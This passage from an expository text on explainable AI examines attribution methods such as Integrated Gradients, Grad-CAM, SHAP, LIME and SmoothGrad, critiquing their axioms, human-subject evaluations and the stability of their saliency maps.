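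Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT, LRP and Deep SHAP fail implementation invariance. Deep SHAP's scores for a product of three inputs, for example, changed with the order of multiplication. This could mislead people in practice, because training can end with different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation would then depend on which weights training happened to produce. Integrated Gradients uses only the gradients of the overall function, which do not depend on how the network computes it. It is complete because the changes in the function along the path from the baseline to the input add up to the total change in output.

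The axioms rule out some bad methods, but satisfying them is weak evidence that a method's scores help anyone. Wang and colleagues caution that the axioms may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation. An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000 unknown scores, and completeness fixes only their sum. The remaining axioms would have to be strong enough to determine the individual scores.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

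Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy the dummy axiom, implementation invariance, completeness and linearity. Path methods add up gradients along some route, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. They also argued that among these routes, only the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, preserves symmetry.

They took step one from an economic theorem about how customers should share the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In the economic setting, the total cost never falls when a customer demands more, and nobody's share is negative, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. The theorem covers only routes on which every feature moves steadily towards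 its final value, but once negative scores are allowed, scores computed along a route that doubles back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired step one by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline to the input. With this axiom, every method that qualifies is an average over steady routes.

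Step two also had a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found other routes that preserve symmetry. These routes are straight when the features in question have equal values and bend otherwise, which the symmetry axiom allows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. With this requirement, Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single steady route and preserves symmetry.

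Requiring a "single steady route" excludes SHAP by assumption. Shapley values average over many routes, one for each order of switching on the features, and they satisfy all the 2017 axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this, but preferred Integrated Gradients partly because it needs less computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

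Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved versions that do not assume a single route, but each needs a stronger axiom. One axiom, proportionality, requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ is 64 at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives scores of 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while Shapley's rule gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admitted that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Another version replaces proportionality with a different rule. If the output rises at least as steeply with one feature as with another everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as high as the second's. This rule seems easier to accept, but someone who prefers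 Shapley values could still reasonably reject it.

### Two defensible answers to one question

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated the choice with the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

On the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller number, so only raising x₁ raises the output, and Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1, 0). Shapley's rule introduces the features one at a time. The first adds nothing because the other is still 0, and the second adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

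The example also shows how easily someone could misread a score of zero. Resetting x₂ to its baseline of 0 would drop the output from 1 to 0, just as resetting x₁ would. A doctor who saw a zero next to a measurement might well conclude, wrongly, that the prediction did not depend on it.

When the two numbers are close, a small change in the input can also make Integrated Gradients move all the credit from one feature to the other. It gives (1, 0) for the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) for (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 both times. Shapley's rule gives (1/2, 1/2) for both. Lundstrom and colleagues identified a common class of functions for which Integrated Gradients can be this sensitive to the input, so a method can satisfy all of the 2017 axioms and still fail the stability requirement.

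In other cases Integrated Gradients looks more sensible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Shapley's rule splits the credit equally, which they thought naive, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it. They still concluded that there is probably no single best attribution method, and that the choice should depend on which axioms suit the application.

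### Choosing the baseline

As with SHAP, the scores depend on the baseline, and a different baseline can reverse the result. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline where the network's score is close to zero, so that the attributions roughly divide up the prediction itself. They added that the baseline should also contain no signal. If it were a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" was zero, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. They used a black image for images and an all-zero embedding for text. The zero embedding does not correspond to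 any real word, but they argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

A black baseline makes Integrated Gradients miss black objects, as it did with LIME, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for a black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black feathers would always score zero even if the network used them to recognise the bird. Gradient × input has the same flaw.

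A white baseline hides white objects instead. A uniform grey baseline, set to the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, would hide pixels of exactly that grey. Lundstrom and colleagues list several proposed remedies. One is to average the scores from a black baseline and a white one, so that black pixels get a score from the white baseline. Another is to average the scores over many training images used as baselines. The scores then explain how the prediction differs from the network's average output on those images, much as SHAP averages over other people's incomes in a loan model.

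Starting from training images also reduces a problem with the route, which can pass through images unlike the training data, such as very dark copies of a photograph. Sarpong and Commey note that training does not constrain the gradients there. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised Shapley values for a similar reliance on unnatural inputs. One alternative starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it. This keeps the images more natural, but the scores no longer divide neatly among the original pixels.

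None of these baselines is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know why a network chose "blackbird" over "crow" might do best with a picture of a crow as the baseline. Readers need to know which baseline the scores refer to, and a heatmap alone does not show this.

### Grad-CAM

Maps of pixel gradients also often look much the same for different classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" may highlight both animals. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by taking gradients near the end of the network, where it has already combined pixels into parts of objects.

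Their method is for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) normally uses the last layer of these maps, because later layers lose track of where things are. It works as follows:

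1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², and so on.
2. Choose a class c and compute the gradient of its raw score yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the cells of each map to get one weight per map.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight.
5. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

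In symbols, with Z as the number of cells in a map:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

Suppose one filter responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.4. In a cell over the cat's head, the responses are 4 and 0, so the weighted total is 2. In a cell over the dog's head, the responses are 0 and 3, so the total is −1.2, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. The map for "cat" therefore shows only the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative totals because these are likely to belong to other classes, and found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

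An earlier method, CAM, drew similar maps but worked only for networks with a particular final layer. To use it on other networks, people had to rebuild and retrain them, which raised one network's classification error by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM works without changing or retraining the network. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions, the error in locating ImageNet objects was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues on the same network. Like the butterfly's box, this test measures whether the map finds the object. If a network relied on the background, a faithful map would highlight the background and score badly.

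Unlike those of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM's values do not add up to the prediction and cannot show evidence against a class. Because each weight is an average over the whole grid, a filter's response counts equally everywhere, even if the network uses that filter only in one corner of the image. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, which was enough to show that the cat mattered but not whether its stripes did.

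### Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a method from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. It computes something like the gradient for each pixel but changes what happens at every ReLU on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image. An older method, DeconvNet, ignores that condition and passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

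| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a result, a pixel stands out only if a path of active units, with a positive slope at every step, connects it to the output, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains for a close variant. The maps have many more blank pixels and show crisp edges and textures, but they are no longer gradients of anything the network computes. They hide features that count against the class, and they fail sensitivity for the same reason gradients do. Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps for "cat" and "dog" nearly identical, and other researchers later found that the maps look much the same even when the network's weights are random.

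Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, after smoothly enlarging the Grad-CAM map to full size. For the class "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues took this to mean that the stripes were important for recognising that kind of cat. They also used Guided Grad-CAM images in their study of whether explanations help people judge a network.

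Guided Grad-CAM images show more detail than the evidence supports. Grad-CAM selects the region for the class, but the detail inside it comes from Guided Backpropagation, which hardly distinguishes one class from another. A viewer cannot tell from the image whether the stripes appear because the network used them to identify a tiger cat or because they are strong edges that would show up for almost any class.

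## How the first papers tested trust

The papers that introduced LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP all included experiments with people, and so did the paper on Grad-CAM++, an early refinement of Grad-CAM. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed sorting such tests by who takes part and what they do:

- Application-grounded: experts do their real task with the help of the explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
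- Human-grounded: people, often without special training, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded: nobody takes part, and researchers compute some measure that stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought application-grounded tests gave strong evidence because they directly measure whether the system serves its purpose, although experts' time is expensive. They considered functionally-grounded tests most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the measure.

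### LIME's simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues began with simulated users. They took the book and DVD reviews from their recall test and labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, as if users already knew that these words, like the newsgroup headers, should not count. They counted a prediction as truly untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only LIME's linear model and distrusted the prediction if removing the same words from that model changed its output.

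LIME did better than three other methods on both sets of reviews and for all four kinds of model, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. But the comparison was uneven, because two of the other methods did not measure how much each word contributed to a prediction. Their simulated users therefore distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared in the explanation. One of these methods picked ten words at random, and if a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, about 94% of its lists would contain at least one. Its user would then distrust nearly every prediction. The simulated users of the third method followed the same rule as LIME's, so LIME's lead over that method is better evidence.

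In a second simulation, a simulated user chose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 20% of the examples of one class and 10% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both, which made it a spurious feature. They trained pairs of forests until they found two whose validation scores were within 0.1% of each other but whose test scores differed by at least 5%. The user looked at a few explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that relied on marked words. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest most often when SP-LIME had selected the explanations.

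Both simulations are functionally grounded. The simulated user recognises every bad word it sees and always draws the right conclusion, so the simulations assume that people read attributions correctly. They are reasonable evidence that LIME's scores contain enough information for an ideal reader.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism again for their first test with people. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version from which they had removed many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifiers on text from outside the newsgroups.

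| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the test score would choose the original classifier, which did only slightly better than guessing on the web pages.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each of them saw six documents, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that removes one word at a time, and the documents were either random or selected by the SP-LIME algorithm, which made four conditions with 100 people each.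 People were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions, and did best with LIME explanations of documents selected by SP-LIME.

LIME's experiment with people is one of the better early designs. The question had a right answer, and people had to pick one of two classifiers, so becoming more suspicious of both would not have helped them. *Interpretability and Explainability*, a survey from 2020, cites the experiment as a good example of human-grounded evaluation.

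However, all 400 judgements were about the same pair of classifiers, so the study shows little about how people would do with other models. Words such as "Posting" also made the flaw easy to see. The greedy explanations worked well too, which suggests that almost any sensible list of influential words would have revealed the problem. The study also had no comparison group who read the same documents and saw only the predictions, without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues instead compared their participants' choices with the test score, which was misleading by design.

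### Improving a classifier by removing words

In the next experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten explained predictions, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and another round of the same process produced 250. None of the participants knew about the web pages the researchers used to measure the results.

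Accuracy on the web pages rose both when SP-LIME selected the predictions and when they were selected at random, but it rose more with SP-LIME. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took under 11 minutes. With SP-LIME, people removed about 200 words in the rounds leading to each final classifier. Of these words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the users, and 68 were chosen by all of them.

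This experiment gives the paper's best evidence that explanations are useful, because accuracy on unseen web pages does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. It is close to application-grounded, since developers do remove bad features, although here crowd workers removed them. But again there was no group without LIME. People might have found many of the same words in a list of the most common words in each class, where "Posting" would probably have been near the top. The experiment also included no questions about trust.

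### The wolf and the husky

To test trust itself, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two animals apart using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

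The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The experiment had four steps:

1. The students saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky.
2. They answered three questions: whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.
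3. They saw the same photographs again, now with LIME explanations that highlighted the important patches.
4. They answered the same questions again.

Three independent evaluators then read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
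| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large for such a small group, and the explanations plausibly caused most of it. The students who had guessed snow at first had also guessed other patterns, and they were much more certain afterwards. But students could have worked out the answer from the ten photographs alone, because snow accounted for all ten predictions, including both mistakes, and nearly half the students had noticed it without help.

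There was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the other students would have noticed the snow on a second look. Every student saw the photographs and answered the same questions twice, and being asked again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, later proposed a standard that would address this, in which everyone does the same task but a randomly chosen group does it without the explanation. In one experiment they suggested, which closely resembles the snow question, researchers first establish why a model made certain mistakes, then compare how often people find the reason with and without explanations.

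The fall in trust from 10 students to 3 is harder to interpret, because they judged only one classifier, a bad one that they were right to distrust. If seeing any heatmap made people more suspicious of any model, the result would have been the same and would still have counted as a success. To rule this out, the experiment needed a second classifier that recognised the animals themselves. Explanations that calibrate trust should lower it for the snow classifier and maintain or raise it for the good one. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust also requires comparing a better model with a worse one.

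Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small, but concluded that explanations help people know when not to trust a classifier and why. The experiment is reasonably good evidence that explanations help people see why a model shouldn't be trusted, at least when those people have training in machine learning and the flaw is this extreme. It does not show that people can tell when to distrust a model, because the participants never saw a trustworthy one.

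### Two networks with the same predictions

Selvaraju and colleagues compared a better image network, VGG-16, with a worse one, the older AlexNet. The two scored 79.09 and 69.20 on a standard measure of accuracy for the photographs in the study. The comparison used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Each of 54 Mechanical Turk workers saw the name of the object and a map from each network, and rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable), with 0 for no difference. Each network was listed first about half the time.

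VGG-16 got an average score of 1.00, meaning slightly more reliable, with Guided Backpropagation maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps. Because the predictions were identical, the preference for VGG-16 could only have come from the maps. A control group was therefore less necessary, since people who saw no maps would have had no basis for a preference.

The main weakness is that the test compared only two networks, so the more accurate one might simply have produced better-looking maps. Guided Backpropagation's score of 1.00 makes this a serious possibility. Its maps look much the same even for a network with random weights, yet people used them to pick the better network. They may have been responding to crisper edges that come from VGG-16's design and have little to do with what it learned. A stronger test would use many pairs of networks, including some where the less accurate one makes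 the sharper maps.

The study also left out every photograph that either network got wrong, so it tested trust in a model rather than in individual predictions. It didn't test whether people could tell which of a network's answers to reject, which is mostly what someone using one network needs to know.

In a separate study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could read the maps. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 workers which object the map showed. People were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

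The paper also describes a case where the researchers found a fault themselves. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same search but got only 82% right in a later test. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network was using faces and hair, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, it got 90% right on a more balanced test set.

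This example is more realistic than the wolf and the husky because the bias came from a real search engine. But the method's inventors read the maps themselves, and they could also have found the bias by counting the men and women in the training pictures or in the pictures the model got wrong.

### Preference reported as trust

Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's weights so that the map covers more of each object, and all the objects when there are several. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods in a study headed "Evaluating Human Trust". Thirteen people who knew nothing about deep learning looked at 250 photographs, each with one map from each method. They chose the map they felt best described the object, or "same" if the two looked alike.

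The researchers split one point per photograph among the answers, in proportion to how many people chose each. Grad-CAM++ got 109.69 points, Grad-CAM got 56.08, and "same" got 84.23. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM++ "invokes greater trust in the model that makes the decision".

This conclusion does not follow, because a person can prefer one map to another without trusting the network any more or less. The task also favours methods whose maps cover the whole object, even if the network used only a small part of it, so it measures plausibility, or whether an explanation looks right to people. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this is the most basic sort of human-grounded test, a forced choice between two explanations.

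Even if the participants had rated their trust, a higher rating for Grad-CAM++ would not have been a good sign, because the network was equally reliable in both cases. Both methods explained the same predictions from the same VGG-16 network. The researchers had also chosen the five classes on which the network did best, which left few mistakes for participants to catch.

Other researchers copied the design. In *SS-CAM* (2020), Wang, Naidu and colleagues showed ten people 250 photographs, each with six maps, and asked which map explained the object best. The better of their two new methods got 20.60% of the choices, and the next most popular method got 16.84%. They reported this as a result about human trust.

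### SHAP and human intuition

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP's scores match how people divide credit. They described two simple situations to Mechanical Turk workers and asked them to assign credit for the result in each.

In the first study, 30 people saw a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if neither. They had to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Shapley's rule gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. In the second study, 52 people divided the winnings of three men who earned a dollar for each question that the best of them got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they won $5 in total. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

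The participants were asked to divide credit, which is what Shapley's rule was designed for, so this agreement is not very surprising. A doctor may instead want to know, for example, what would happen if the fever went away. The sickness score would rise from 2 to 5, and nobody could tell this from the +1 assigned to fever.

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. This is a sensible check for a model with two inputs, but people want attributions for networks they do not understand. The study involved no neural network and no predictions to accept or reject, so Lundberg and Lee claimed only that SHAP was closer to human intuition, not that the study measured trust.

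### How many papers test with people

None of these experiments was fully application-grounded. No doctor, judge or loan officer used the explanations to make decisions at work, although such decisions were a major reason for developing the methods. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey of explanation methods for language models, noted that researchers in that field rarely run application-grounded tests because the tests are slow and each applies to only one use.

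Many later papers did not test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people. Those 128 papers make up 0.7% of the full set.

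The real share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human study without reading them. Their search terms were also narrow, and did not match the phrase "with human subjects" in the abstract of the LIME paper or "human studies" in that of the Grad-CAM paper. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have included tests with people.

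Smaller surveys they cite give higher figures. Meike Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation of explanations with users, while one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence. Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. For papers at the main conferences, one in five is probably a better estimate than 0.7%, but even at that rate most included no test of whether their explanations helped anyone.

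Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to stand in for doctors, pilots or security experts. Suh and colleagues found that many studies only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

In medicine, at least, researchers now test explanations with users more often than they did when the first attribution papers came out. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, all but two from 2019 or later.

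## Making attributions stable

Raw gradient maps usually look grainy. Many of the brightest pixels lie on the object, but others are scattered over the background with no discernible pattern. A change to a photograph too small to notice can also move the bright pixels elsewhere, even when the prediction stays the same. From 2017, researchers tried to make attributions steadier, at first by averaging maps and later by training networks whose explanations change less.

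### Where the noise comes from

The gradient of a ReLU network with respect to its input is constant within small regions of the input space and jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Training adjusts the network to get its outputs right but doesn't directly constrain this gradient. The class score can therefore follow a sensible overall trend while its gradient changes sharply between nearby inputs.

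In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found such jumps in Google's Inception network. They moved in tiny steps from one photograph towards a noisy copy that looked identical to the human eye. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably from step to step.

A function with one input shows how this can happen:

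S(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

A simple example is the score S(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.001, so a graph of S looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But the exact slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. It is 2 at x = 0 and about 0 at x = 0.00314, so a saliency map would show x as very important at the first point and irrelevant at the second.

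### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the swings away. Their method, SmoothGrad, has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to each.
2. Compute a gradient map for every copy.
3. Average the maps.

If M(x) is the gradient map for the image x, the SmoothGrad map is

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The noise level σ is usually given as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with 10% to 20% noise, although the ideal level varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. The method also works with other gradient-based attributions, including Integrated Gradients, but it requires computing each attribution dozens of times.

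In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 covers several full waves of the ripple, so the slopes above and below 1 cancel out and their average is almost exactly 1 at every x. An estimate from 50 samples would typically be off by about 0.1, because the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.7 and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

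Because the slope of an averaged function equals the average of the slopes, SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred network, whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that image. This description is useful if the blurred network behaves much like the real one, as it does in the example. But if the real network recognises an animal by fine texture in its fur, 20% noise may destroy the texture, and the SmoothGrad map would then leave out something the prediction depends on.

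Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, disputed that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expanded the average into a series that starts with the ordinary gradient and adds terms with higher derivatives, and they found no term in it that stood for smoothing. But their series is exactly what one gets by expanding a Gaussian-blurred gradient. With a single input it begins

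M(x) + (σ²/2) M″(x) + (σ⁴/8) M⁗(x) + …

The added terms together produce the smoothing. In the ripple example, they sum to almost exactly −cos(1000x), which cancels the ripple in the gradient and leaves 1. The mathematics of Seo and colleagues therefore supports the original account of SmoothGrad.

VarGrad, a variant that Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average. Seo and colleagues also showed, more usefully, that the ordinary gradient drops out of this calculation, leaving only higher derivatives. For the linear model f = 10a + b, the gradients are 10 and 1 for every noisy copy, so VarGrad gives both features a score of zero. For the function with the ripple it gives 0.5, all of which comes from the ripple. VarGrad maps look clean and sparse, but they show where the network's slope changes most, not how much each feature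 contributes to the prediction.

### Judging the maps by eye

Nobody knew what a correct map for Inception looked like, so Smilkov and colleagues compared the methods by eye. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background and, when a picture contained two objects, whether the map for one of them highlighted that object and not the other. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on pictures with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

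These comparisons measure plausibility, so highlighting the background would count against a method even if the network used that background, as with the cabbage butterfly and its leaf. Display choices also affected the results. A few pixels have gradients so large that the rest of the map looks black beside them, so Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" leaves open whether the scattered pixels are a meaningless by-product of rapidly fluctuating gradients or whether the network really uses them. The paper acknowledges that one cannot tell in advance whether the noise reflects "an underlying truth about how networks perform classification". It treats the first explanation as more likely and offers measurements of the fluctuating gradients as evidence. Those measurements show that the gradients fluctuate, but not that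 the fluctuations have no effect on what the network does.

### Putting a number on stability

To compare methods without relying on their looks, researchers needed a measure of stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. If φ(x) is the list of scores for the input x, this is

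L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all inputs y within a small distance of x

A lower value means a more stable explanation. In the ripple example, L reaches about 1,000 for the raw gradient, because the gradient can change by 1,000 times as much as x does. For the exact SmoothGrad average, L is practically zero.

L is a worst case, so computing it requires searching for the y that changes the explanation most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could search efficiently only on their own type of network. For the other methods they tried only 40 candidates for LIME and 200 for the rest, so the true values are at least as high as the reported ones. They concluded that most of the popular methods were unstable, especially LIME and SHAP. In one example, adding faint noise to a handwritten digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations.

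The comparison is probably too harsh on LIME and SHAP. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran both with only 100 samples per explanation, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 when they timed LIME. With so few samples, two explanations of the same input can differ by chance. Dividing a chance difference by a tiny distance between inputs gives a huge L, even if the method would be stable with more samples.

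Other measures avoid some of these problems. If readers look only at the most important features, researchers can count how many of the top k features stay in the top k, or calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of scores. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) averaged stability over nearby inputs instead of taking the worst case, and used a scale from 0 to 1 so that scores for different methods and datasets can be compared. They also generated neighbours that resemble real data, because a loan applicant with slightly different but realistic finances is a better test than an impossible combination of values.

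### How far the maps move

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much attributions change when an image's appearance and predicted class stay the same. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly.

They began by randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255). For all three methods, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes chosen to disturb the map had a much larger effect. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the highlights from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb, but it was still vulnerable.

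Random noise changes the maps less visibly than the result suggests. The top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of the roughly 50,000 in a typical ImageNet picture, and a highlight that moves to the neighbouring pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues noted that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A viewer who only wants to know whether the network relied on the dog would therefore usually get the same answer, unlike one who reads meaning into individual pixels. The truck and the cloud are a bigger concern because that map would mislead any viewer.

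Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found barely visible changes to a photograph that made its map closely resemble the map for an entirely different one. In one example, the map for a picture of a dog showed the outline of a cat. They tested six methods, including LRP and Guided Backpropagation, on 100 images each. The changes never altered the VGG-16 network's classification and typically shifted its outputs by around 0.001.

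Such extreme changes are unlikely to happen by accident. They matter mainly when someone has a reason to mislead, such as a company that wants an auditor to see harmless explanations. In ordinary use, the results for random noise are more relevant because cameras and scanners add noise.

### Curved surfaces in many dimensions

Both groups traced the problem to the shape of the network's function. All the images that get exactly the same score for "dog" form a surface in the space of possible images, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to that surface. Moving along a nearly flat surface changes the gradient's direction only slightly, but a short step along a sharply curved one changes it a lot, even though the score stays the same.

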